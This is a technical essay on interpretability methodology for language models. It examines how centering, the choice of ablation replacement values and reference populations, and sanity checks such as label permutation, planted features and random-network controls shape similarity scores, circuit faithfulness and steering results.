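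Holmström and colleagues instead attribute CKA's poor result to the direction shared by all activations. They argue that this direction inflates CKA, which would account for its narrow range of 0.58–0.73 across the models. But their appendix describes centering each coordinate before computing CKA, which removes a constant offset exactly. If their code does this, the offset cannot have inflated CKA.

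One more likely explanation is that CKA is unaffected by rotating one language relative to another. Suppose a model represents French exactly as it represents English, but along entirely different directions. CKA would be 1, but a classifier trained on English activations would use the wrong directions for French. ANC and ILO would detect the difference because ANC compares the same coordinates and ILO is high only when the languages occupy the same region.

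Sentence length might also contribute. Averaging activations over a sentence's tokens divides a massive activation at the first token by the number of tokens, so a value of 1,000 becomes 50 for 20 tokens and 25 for 40. The dominant direction of the averaged activations would then mostly encode length. Because long sentences tend to have long translations, this would produce a moderate CKA in any model with massive activations. Recomputing the score without first tokens would test this explanation. Small-sample bias is another possible cause, because the study used the uncorrected formula with 1,012 sentences. This bias would be larger in models whose variance is spread over many directions.

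CKA can also disagree with neighbor-based measures when none of these problems is present. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can rank all distances identically, and so agree on every input's neighbors, while CKA is low. This happens if one representation stretches long distances more than short ones.

Centering by subtracting the overall mean changed ILO by an average of only 0.003, even though these models are highly anisotropic. An offset can therefore dominate cosine similarity while barely affecting how often a token's neighbors come from other languages. Subtracting each language's own mean would also remove average differences between languages.

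### A higher correlation that hides a worse match

Centering can also raise a score while making the comparison of interest worse, as it did for the demographic profiles in *Readable, Faithful, Used*. The study applies RSA to profiles that combine two attributes, such as age group and political party. In the survey data, the distance between two profiles is the average difference between their answers, accounting for the order of the answer options. In Mistral-7B, it is the cosine distance between activations at the end of prompts describing the profiles. The table gives the rank correlations between the two sets of distances at layer 17.

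| Pairs of profiles | Raw activations | Centered activations |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The three correlations within types fell, while the overall correlation rose at this and every other layer. Only 2,364 of the 14,196 pairs among 169 profiles are between profiles of the same type, so the overall correlation can rise even when the correlations within types fall.

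For example, suppose three pairs of profiles have the same type and three have different types, and we rank the six distances from 1 (closest) to 6.

| Pair | Survey | Raw activations | Centered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Same type, B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Same type, C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Different types, D | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Different types, E | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Different types, F | 6 | 5 | 6 |

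Centering raises the correlation over all six pairs from 0.20 to 0.89 because it puts every same-type pair closer together than every different-type pair. But within each kind of pair, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. Something similar probably happened in the real data. Prompts of one type share wording, such as "age group" or "political party affiliation", so their activations are likely to form a cluster. Subtracting the mean over all types moves the origin to a point between these clusters, which increases the angles between them. The study likewise attributes the higher correlation over all pairs to differences in scale between types.

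Whether this gain matters depends on the question. Someone comparing opinions within a type should ignore it, and might try subtracting that type's mean instead.

### Does centering make models more alike?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, report a much more consistent benefit. They compared 30 representations from text, image and language models, using pictures and captions from the COCO dataset. Their main score was the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbors in two models, averaged over ten random samples of 1,000 items. Centering the activations and then scaling each one back to length 1 raised this overlap for all pairs of models. Results were similar on two other datasets and, for nearly all pairs, with other measures, including ordinary and debiased CKA.

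There is a good reason to expect centering to help. If activations have length 1 and mean μ, the cosine between items x and y is

x · y = μ · y + (x − μ) · y

The term μ · y is the same for every x, so items with a large μ · y tend to be near everything. If these items differ between models, the models' neighbor lists will disagree. Centering removes the term, leaving (x − μ) · (y − μ), which ranks candidates by (x − μ) · y alone.

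Centering cannot explain the higher CKA scores, though, because CKA subtracts the mean anyway. Those gains must come from rescaling the centered activations to length 1, which puts every item at the same distance from the mean and so limits the influence of the few extreme items that can dominate CKA. Reporting neighbor overlap after each step would show how much of the gain in overlap comes from centering.

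The higher neighbor overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. Randomly shuffling which items correspond in the two models would give an expected overlap of 10/999, or about 1%, with or without centering. Preprocessing can change the ordinary CKA score even on shuffled pairs, so a gain in CKA is convincing only if it exceeds the change on shuffled pairs.

Even a gain that exceeds chance could come from an irrelevant feature that both models represent, such as caption length in a comparison of two language models. A direct test, suggested by the demographic study, is to recompute the overlap among captions of similar length or pictures of the same kind of scene. If centering increases the overlap only across such groups, the models have become more similar in how they separate the groups, not in how they arrange items within them.

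Centering can make two models agree more closely while moving both further from human judgments, so greater agreement does not establish greater accuracy. A gain that also appears in comparisons with survey answers and in transfer between languages would be stronger evidence that centering uncovered a useful structure.

Researchers who try several preprocessing steps and report the best one also need to correct for that selection. When *Readable, Faithful, Used* shuffled the profile labels and picked the best of 1,024 attention heads, the 95th percentile of the resulting chance correlations was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of profile. Choosing among a few kinds of preprocessing inflates scores less than choosing among a thousand heads, but the same shuffling test can measure the inflation.

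## The replacement value in ablation experiments

A transformer has no "off" setting for a component, so an ablation experiment has to replace the component's output with some vector. Every later layer computes with that vector, so part of the measured effect comes from it. Using a mean as the replacement changes the network's computation, whereas subtracting a mean before computing a similarity score does not.

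### What mean ablation leaves in place

Let h(x) be a component's output for input x, and let μ be its average output over a reference population. Then

h(x) = μ + [h(x) − μ]

The bracketed term is the deviation from the mean, which distinguishes x from a typical reference input. Zero ablation removes both the mean and the deviation. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, so it does not test anything the component does identically for every reference input.

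Caples and Neuhaus used mean ablation to find circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task, and built them from sparse autoencoder features. In their coding task, features for "this is Python" were the same in every sample, so mean ablation left them in place and the circuits didn't need to include them. Caples and Neuhaus wanted this, because zero ablation would have added every feature that any part of the task requires. But such a circuit doesn't show that the model can complete the code without representing the programming language.

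The reference population determines how much of a feature mean ablation removes. Suppose a component outputs 1 for Python and 0 for other text, and a share p of the reference population is Python. Its mean output is p, so mean ablation lowers its output on a Python prompt from 1 to p. This removes none of the feature if p = 1, half of it if p = 0.5, and 90% of it if p = 0.1.

Mean ablation can also hide the effect of a component's deviation from its mean if the metric is badly chosen. Suppose the metric is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and the component affects this difference linearly. The deviations average to zero over the reference population, so removing them leaves the average metric unchanged even if the component determines every answer. Using the score for the correct answer minus the score for the incorrect one avoids this cancellation.

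### Values that the component never produces

Mean ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Suppose a component outputs +3 for half of all inputs and −3 for the rest. Its mean is 0, which it never outputs. If 90% of inputs give +3 and the rest give −3, the mean is 2.4, which it never outputs either.

Now suppose a later layer squares this output. The square is 9 for every real input, but mean ablation changes it to 0 in the balanced case and 5.76 in the unbalanced one. If the model's answer depends on the square being 9, this change makes the answer worse, even though the square contains no information about which input the model received.

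The result is different for a layer that uses only the sign. In the unbalanced case, the mean of 2.4 has the same sign as +3, so mean ablation preserves the sign for 90% of inputs. Copying the output from a randomly chosen input preserves it for 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. In the balanced case, copying preserves the sign for 50% of inputs, while the mean is 0, which is neither positive nor negative.

### Four ways to choose the replacement

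Zero ablation needs no reference data, but it assumes that an output of zero is neutral for later layers. This assumption matters little if the mean activation μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of the 1% of units most associated with each of several grammatical phenomena. The accuracy drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988–0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where mean activations were close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means often differed significantly from zero.

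If the mean activation μ is large, the effect of zero ablation is hard to interpret. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed roughly five to ten attention heads from a circuit for trivia questions in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's scores on all four mathematics and science benchmarks fell to zero. The heads might compute something essential to each problem, or they might only supply a constant that later layers need. Mean ablation could help distinguish these explanations.

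Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference population, often computed separately for each token position. This assumes that anything constant across that population is irrelevant to the question being studied, and that later layers still work properly when given an average.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produces on another input. The component does produce this value, but the value may conflict with the rest of the current input. For example, if the copied output identifies the wrong name, the ablation removes information about the right name and also adds information about the wrong one.

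If the output has mean μ and total variance V, the mean squared change is ‖μ‖² + V for zero ablation, V for mean ablation and 2V for resampling. The change from resampling is twice that from mean ablation because both the original and the replacement vary. Replacing the output with the average of n randomly chosen reference outputs gives V(1 + 1/n), so resampling is the case n = 1 and mean ablation is the limit for large n.

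Many studies instead pair each input with one that differs only in the relevant fact. This reduces conflicts, but the copied output still contains whatever the two inputs share, so some information about the current input remains.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define g(a) as the average loss on the task when the component always outputs a, where the loss measures how far the predictions move from the original model's. They start a at the component's mean and use gradient descent to find the value a* that minimizes g. Any replacement A chosen independently of the input has an expected loss of

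E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

so zero, mean and unpaired resample ablation can never do less damage than the best constant.

Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", in which the replacement adds misleading information or puts the model into an unfamiliar state. Every constant removes the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond g(a*) to spoofing.

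They compared the methods on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using the name-prediction task described below. The middle column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from paired inputs.

| Method | Optimal damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with paired inputs |
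|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

The inequality guarantees that no share exceeds 100%, but the size of the gaps is empirical. If later layers were linear and the loss were squared error, the mean would be the best constant and its share would be 100%. The actual share of 33% suggests that most of the damage from mean ablation came from the value inserted rather than the information removed.

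Optimal ablation still depends on the data, because g is an average over the task inputs. The best constant can also preserve information that all those inputs share. In an all-Python dataset, it could still encode that the input is Python, as the mean would.

### Choosing a reference population on purpose

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose their reference population to remove one kind of information and keep another. They studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. On average, the model scored the correct name 3.56 higher than the other name.

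"Interpretability in the Wild" rejects zero ablation because zero is arbitrary, later components may rely on the average output as a constant bias, and the results were noisy in practice. But replacing an output with its average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, since this is true of every sentence in the task.

They therefore computed the means from sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". If μ_task is a component's mean on the original sentences and μ_ABC its mean on the three-name sentences, ablation subtracts

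h(x) − μ_ABC = [h(x) − μ_task] + [μ_task − μ_ABC]

The first bracket contains the particular names, and the second contains the differences between the two populations, including the repetition of a name. Both populations have the same grammar, so the grammar remains in μ_ABC.

Wang and colleagues also computed separate means for each of their 15 sentence templates. The same token position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have mixed grammatical roles.

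Their circuit had 26 attention heads, each included only at particular token positions, and covered 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When they mean-ablated the rest, the average difference between the two names' scores fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original value. They left the feed-forward blocks intact, so this result does not show that the 26 heads can do the task alone.

Even with a carefully chosen replacement value, the rest of the network can compensate for an ablation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The small drop does not show that the ablated heads were unimportant in the original model.

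### How much the choices change a circuit's score

The 87% measures faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's behavior. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods.

Replacing the signals on individual connections outside the circuit, instead of the whole outputs of components, raised the score substantially. With the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues consider this version the best match to the original hypothesis. Switching from mean ablation to resampling lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

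The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. With seven sentences, each random name can still contribute a seventh of its usual signal to the average, and by the formula above, the mean squared change is about 14% larger than with a very large sample. The effect of sample size may also help explain why resampling, which uses a single sentence, gave lower scores.

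Miller and colleagues also got higher scores when they computed a percentage for each prompt before averaging. For example, suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Comparing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Percentages varied widely across prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can behave differently from the model on many prompts even when its average score is good.

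Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where the correct circuit should be easy to identify. The program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling replaces it with identical information, so the connection appears unnecessary.

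An earlier study defined the correct circuit using zero ablation but searched for it with methods based on resampling. None of its three search methods fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the circuit and to search for it, and searched over individual connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

For the name-prediction task, they recommend zero ablation to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to find the one that determines which name. But zero ablation risks putting the model into an unfamiliar state. Computing the mean over a wider range of sentences, including many that don't end in a name, would test the first mechanism too, without assuming that zero is neutral.

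### Removing a few components or keeping only a few

The replacement value often matters less when an experiment removes only a few components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B most important for grade-school math problems reduced accuracy on those problems by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. This difference is smaller than the variation between random samples of the data. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) identifies the first feed-forward block as the most important component under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping, though the size of the effect depends on the method.

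Keeping only a circuit and replacing everything else is riskier than replacing the circuit itself. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports both kinds of experiment on the same model. Removing the components of interest gives results of 81% with zero ablation, 74% with mean ablation and 75% with resample ablation. Keeping only those components preserves the model's original prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases respectively.

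Preserving the mean can matter more when many components are ablated together, because their means can add up. Suppose each component's mean has length 1, all the means point the same way, and each deviation from the mean has length 2 in an unrelated direction. For five components, the means add up to a vector of length 5 and the deviations to one of about 4.5. For 500 components, the lengths are 500 and about 45, so removing the means changes the summed output far more than removing the deviations.

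In this case, zero ablation gave the highest score, but that score was misleading. Zero ablation removed components outside the circuit that normally make the predicted token less likely, so the circuit could make that token more likely than the intact model does.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a similar discrepancy in a study of adapting Llama models to low-resource languages. With zero ablation, keeping only one set of heads in the 3-billion-parameter model preserved 69.9% of the full model's accuracy, yet removing that set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper attributes such results to redundancy or to the removal of heads that interfere with the task. Its main experiments use mean activations from the source language instead of zeros.

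### When an apparent specialization depends on the method

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, were given a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must predict "D". The words in each sequence came from one of four frequency bands, except in a control condition that mixed the bands.

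An automated method searched for circuits by removing connections whose resample ablation barely changed the output. Circuits from different bands overlapped somewhat less than repeated circuits from the same band. To test whether these differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all the conditions. They then added the connections unique to one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. A larger gain on that condition than on the others would suggest specialization.

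The table gives this advantage in percentage points, calculated from the reported gains.

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling (p ≤ 0.028) but in none with mean ablation (p ≥ 0.093), and it almost vanished with zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling probably produced the advantage.

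This conclusion is plausible because the corrupted prompts that supplied the replacement values used random words from the same frequency band. The search may have selected connections that work well with that band's replacement values. But the evidence from the other two methods is weak. In the three largest models, the advantage was larger with mean ablation than with resampling, but it wasn't significant. The shared connections alone were at most 0.5% accurate there, so the gains started from near zero. With zero ablation, the circuits in these models were less than 0.4% accurate, so there was almost no performance to compare.

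Pythia-160M is a more informative test. Its unique connections raised accuracy by 12.7 points under zero ablation, both in their own condition and in the others.

Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that a significant result with one ablation method and a nonsignificant result with another does not establish that the methods disagree. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", Pythia-410M had a significant advantage with resampling but not with the other methods. When they compared the methods directly, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

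The better evidence against specialization is that, even with resampling, 81–97% of the accuracy gain from connections unique to one condition carried over to the others.

### A result that held under mean ablation

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) found much larger differences, which persisted under a change of method. They tested circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. One set of circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and another of individual neurons.

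They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that also appears in the circuits of at least half the examples. With their main search method, median consistency was 88.6% for whole components and 3.9% for neurons. They measured specificity as the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average damage to that task from ablating other tasks' circuits. Necessity was the extra damage from removing a circuit rather than a similar random set, as a fraction of the model's original accuracy.

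Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments and repeated the specificity and necessity tests with mean ablation, taking the averages from altered versions of each task's prompts. The table shows the results for two circuit-finding methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Circuits | Specificity, zero | Specificity, mean | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.56 | 0.59 |
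| Components, RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Neuron circuits remained much more specific than component circuits in every comparison of the averages, but individual figures were less stable. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the specificity of the EAP-IG neuron circuits rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points.

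The rerun did not test consistency, because consistency counts the components that circuits share and involves no ablation. It could still depend on a reference population. Both search methods score components by how their activations differ between original and altered prompts, so different alterations might select different circuits.

### Removing a single direction

Researchers can also ablate one direction in the residual stream instead of a whole component. If v is a vector of length 1 that represents a concept, they usually set the activation's value along v to zero:

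x′ = x − (v · x)v

This assumes that zero is the concept's neutral value. An affine edit instead sets the value to that of a chosen reference mean, μ_ref:

x′ = x − (v · x)v + (v · μ_ref)v

Suppose v represents formality, and the average value along it is 4 for slang, 6 for everyday prose and 9 for legal contracts. Zero is further from everyday prose than either slang or contracts are, and it lies on the informal side, so projecting to zero would make every text look more informal than slang. An affine edit with everyday prose as the reference sets all three to 6.

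Values like these can arise from the common offset. If the offset has length 100 and a cosine of only 0.06 with v, it adds 6 to every activation's value along v. This can happen even when v is the difference between two means. The subtraction cancels the offset, but v can still have a nonzero dot product with it.

Projecting to zero and the affine edit both remove all variation along v, and their results differ by the same vector, (v · μ_ref)v = 6v, for every input. Projecting to zero is therefore equivalent to making the affine edit and then steering the model by −6v. If the model starts writing slang afterward, the cause may be the steering rather than the loss of information about formality. Adding −6v to unedited activations would show what the shift does by itself.

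Like mean ablation, the affine edit depends on its reference population. A reference set of 90% contracts and 10% slang has a mean of 8.5, so the "neutral" edit would make everyday prose look almost as formal as a contract. LEACE also leaves the mean of its dataset unchanged, so it depends on that dataset in the same way.

Li and Janson's definition of a component includes a single direction, so a researcher could also use the constant that minimizes the loss as the replacement value. That would measure how well the model can perform without information about formality. A researcher who wants to know how the model behaves when a text is neither formal nor informal still has to decide which texts count as neutral.

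## Tests for features that preprocessing removed or created

Which texts count as neutral depends on the question, but a researcher can check how much a finding depends on that choice. There are several ways to do this, and each detects only some errors.

### Planting a known feature

To test whether a pipeline would lose a feature, a researcher can add an artificial one. This involves picking a random direction u along which the activations hardly vary and adding u, scaled by t, to the activations of a fraction π of the inputs. The researcher then runs every preprocessing step, measures how well the method recovers u or identifies the altered inputs, and repeats the test for several values of t and π. These include t = 0, where any apparent recovery is a false positive.

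The share of inputs that have the planted feature, π, matters because the feature's variance is π(1 − π)t². With t = 3, the variance is 2.25 if half the inputs have the feature and 0.81 if a tenth do. A pipeline that keeps only principal components with variance above 1 would preserve the common version and lose the rarer one, although both are equally strong when present.

Researchers can also build an entire dataset from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions. The most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. When all features were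 equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, while the others still recovered almost none. Rarity therefore explains why the TopK SAE missed features, but not why the others failed.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic generator with 16,384 features, some of which occur together or only when a broader feature is present. Its adjustable bias vector can serve as a common offset. The vector's standard length is 0.5, compared with about 28 for a typical activation, so a test of centering would need a much longer vector.

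A method that fails on data with planted features is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because real features may not be linear. Planting a feature at random also cannot reveal confounding, so a researcher testing for that would have to plant it mostly in one kind of text.

Known features can also reveal problems with the scores used to compare preprocessing methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined two disentanglement tests, one for removing a misleading correlation and one for removing a single class. When the first test switched off many dictionary entries, its score was negatively correlated with how well SAEs had recovered the true features. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 entries switched off, both scores fell as training progressed. Whitened ReLU SAEs appeared to gain most on tests of this kind, so these results are another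 reason to discount those gains.

### Permuting labels and refitting the pipeline

A permutation test estimates what score a pipeline would produce if the labels were meaningless:

1. Compute the score s with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels.
3. Repeat every step that used them, including means, covariances and the choice of layer, and compute the score again.
4. Do this B times and calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (B + 1).

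*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 shuffles are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

A label-shuffling test is valid only if the researcher refits the direction after each shuffle. Suppose each of two classes has 100 activations with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, and the classes do not really differ. The difference between their means will have a length of about √(4,096 × 2/100) ≈ 9, so the classes will appear about nine standard deviations apart along it. If the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps this direction, the shuffled classes will usually be less than one standard deviation apart, and the original result will look like very strong evidence of a difference. Refitting the direction after each shuffle gives a separation of about nine every time, the same as in the original data.

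The shuffled-label test detects patterns that algebra or overfitting would produce with any labels. It misses confounds such as text length or topic, because shuffling breaks the labels' connection to these as well as to the intended feature. The choice of what to shuffle also matters. In the debate over concept geometry, shuffled words reproduced the predicted orthogonality only because the categories stayed nested.

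### Language means in a translation model

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) examined whether the encoder of NLLB-200, a Meta model that translates among 200 languages, represents a concept similarly in every language. The study used words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages, and included several controls.

The score divides the average cosine distance between the concepts' mean activations by the average distance between translations of the same concept. A higher score means activations cluster more by concept. The table shows results for words presented without a surrounding sentence.

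| Preprocessing and comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.15 |
| Overall mean subtracted | 1.76 |
| Each language's mean subtracted | 2.46 |
| Each language's mean subtracted, only pairs of languages with different scripts | 2.60 |
| Each language's mean subtracted, concepts permuted within each language | 1.01 |

The permuted score is good evidence that subtracting language means did not create the match between translations. Global centering shows that part of the increase comes from moving the origin. The rest comes from removing differences between languages, which reduced the average distance between translations from 0.574 to 0.411. The distance between concepts could contribute very little, because centering alone makes the average distance between the 101 concept means about 1.01.

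The raw activations already separated concepts well, although Mathewson concludes that they barely did. Mathewson compares their score of 1.15 with a permuted score of 1.01, but that permuted score applies only to centered activations. Without centering, permutation would make all the concept means nearly identical, since each would be the common offset plus an average of 135 arbitrary words. Judging from the reported variances, the permuted score would then be around 0.01. Some of the rise from 1.15 to 2.46 therefore reflects the increase in the permuted score from about 0.01 to 1.01.

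The comparison across scripts makes shared spelling an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out word frequency or part of speech, which tend to be similar for translations in any script. Permuting concepts only among nouns of similar frequency would be one stricter test.

When Mathewson put the words into an English sentence, language accounted for 3.8% of the variance, compared with 25.7% for isolated words. Subtracting language means then raised the score only from 2.25 to 2.69, as expected if there was less language variance to remove. All languages had the same 101 concepts. If the Finnish data had contained mostly verbs, subtracting the Finnish mean would also have removed some of what verbs have in common.

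### Reweighting the dataset

To measure how much a result depends on data composition, a researcher can change the weights of the groups without running the model again:

1. Divide the data into groups, such as topics or languages, and store the mean and covariance of each.
2. Compute the direction or score with the original weights.
3. Count one group twice, update the overall mean and covariance with the mixture formulas, and recompute the result. Repeat this for every group.
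4. Compare the changes with those from random resamples that keep the original weights.

The table applies this to the earlier example of legal, medical and everyday text, starting with equal shares of each. The legal vector is the legal mean minus the overall mean.

| Group counted twice | Rotation of the legal vector | Cosine of medical and everyday text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | −0.32 |
| Legal | 0° | 0.12 |
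| Medical | 7° | −0.60 |
| Everyday | 8° | −0.45 |

The legal vector's direction is fairly stable, although counting legal text twice shortens the vector by a quarter. The cosine changes sign, so it does not show that medical and everyday text are opposed.

Reweighting cannot reveal a dependence on groups that the dataset lacks or that the researcher has not identified. It also cannot restore a feature that is constant across all groups.

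The same approach works for other preprocessing choices. Mathewson removed between zero and ten principal components and found that the ranking of concepts by similarity across languages hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.98). However, removing just one component lowered the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.59.

SAEs must be retrained after each change, so the comparison must allow for differences between training runs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, dictionaries from different runs can be almost as dissimilar as random ones, even when reconstruction seems to have stopped improving. A different dictionary after reweighting would then reveal little about the data.

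### Random directions and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar example for language models, in which a probe on a randomly initialized network predicted the sentiment of movie reviews better than chance.

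In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. In some versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

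To score the SAEs, a language model described when a dictionary entry was active, then used the description to judge whether tokens had been marked correctly. In the largest model, the trained and randomized versions had similar scores, and the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was larger in the smallest model.

One explanation is that a random network preserves structure already present in text. If an input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active, multiplying by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z. The same few entries are active, but their directions have changed. An SAE could therefore find a feature for the word "October" in an untrained network.

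The number of different tokens that activated each entry did distinguish the trained networks from the randomized ones. In trained models, entries responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in randomized models mostly remained specific to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not establish that SAEs find anything beyond what a random network contains. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results in their replies but attributed them partly to the scoring method.

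Korznikov and colleagues instead randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, dictionary entries could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on classification with a single entry (0.69 versus 0.72).

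This version is less random than it sounds, because an entry can stay within the limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas random vectors in Gemma-2-2B have cosines of around 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, but classification accuracy stayed at 0.70 in another. Classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions.

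To test a preprocessing step, a researcher can apply it to activations from a trained network and a random one. If the step raises the score equally in both, the gain probably does not reflect anything learned. But a random network may lack the massive activations that make the step matter in the trained one. Randomly rotating the activations is a control that takes less compute, but it preserves all lengths and angles, so it can test only claims about particular coordinates.

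### Scoring in the original space

A result can look good after preprocessing because the preprocessing discarded whatever the method could not explain. In NLLB-200, concept means account for 60% of the variance in isolated words after language means are subtracted, but only 45% of the original variance. Researchers can check for this by keeping the statistics used in preprocessing, converting the output back to the original units, and comparing it with the original activations.

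How to convert a direction back to the original units depends on whether it is used to read a feature or to write it. With the standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 from the earlier probe example, a direction of (1, 1) after standardization becomes (0.1, 10) in the original units as probe weights, but (10, 0.1) as a steering vector. These are almost perpendicular, so using the wrong conversion would give a very different result.

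This check detects lost information and errors of scale, but it can miss failures in directions with little variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, most of an SAE's error became visible only after researchers removed PC1. Scores from both spaces are useful, but neither score establishes that the features are correct, as the SAEs trained on artificial data showed.

### Intervening on the model

An intervention tests whether the model uses a feature. A researcher adds or removes the feature's direction in the original activations, then measures the intended behavior and several unrelated ones. Random directions of the same length serve as controls. In NLLB-200, one could replace the mean activation for French with the mean for Spanish and check whether the English translation stays the same.

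Intervening on a feature can expose one that preprocessing created and the model does not use. A lack of effect is harder to interpret than an effect, because other parts of the network may compensate for the intervention.

A successful intervention can also be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues used SAE entries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, while preserving others, such as its language. A fully trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74 across most sparsity levels, while one with completely random dictionary directions scored 0.57–0.62. The procedure learns which entries to alter, so it can combine many random directions into a useful edit.

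Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, proved that different steering vectors can have the same effect. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes to an activation affect the model's scores for possible next tokens. Adding αv to the activation changes those scores by approximately αJv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then

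J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ works too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

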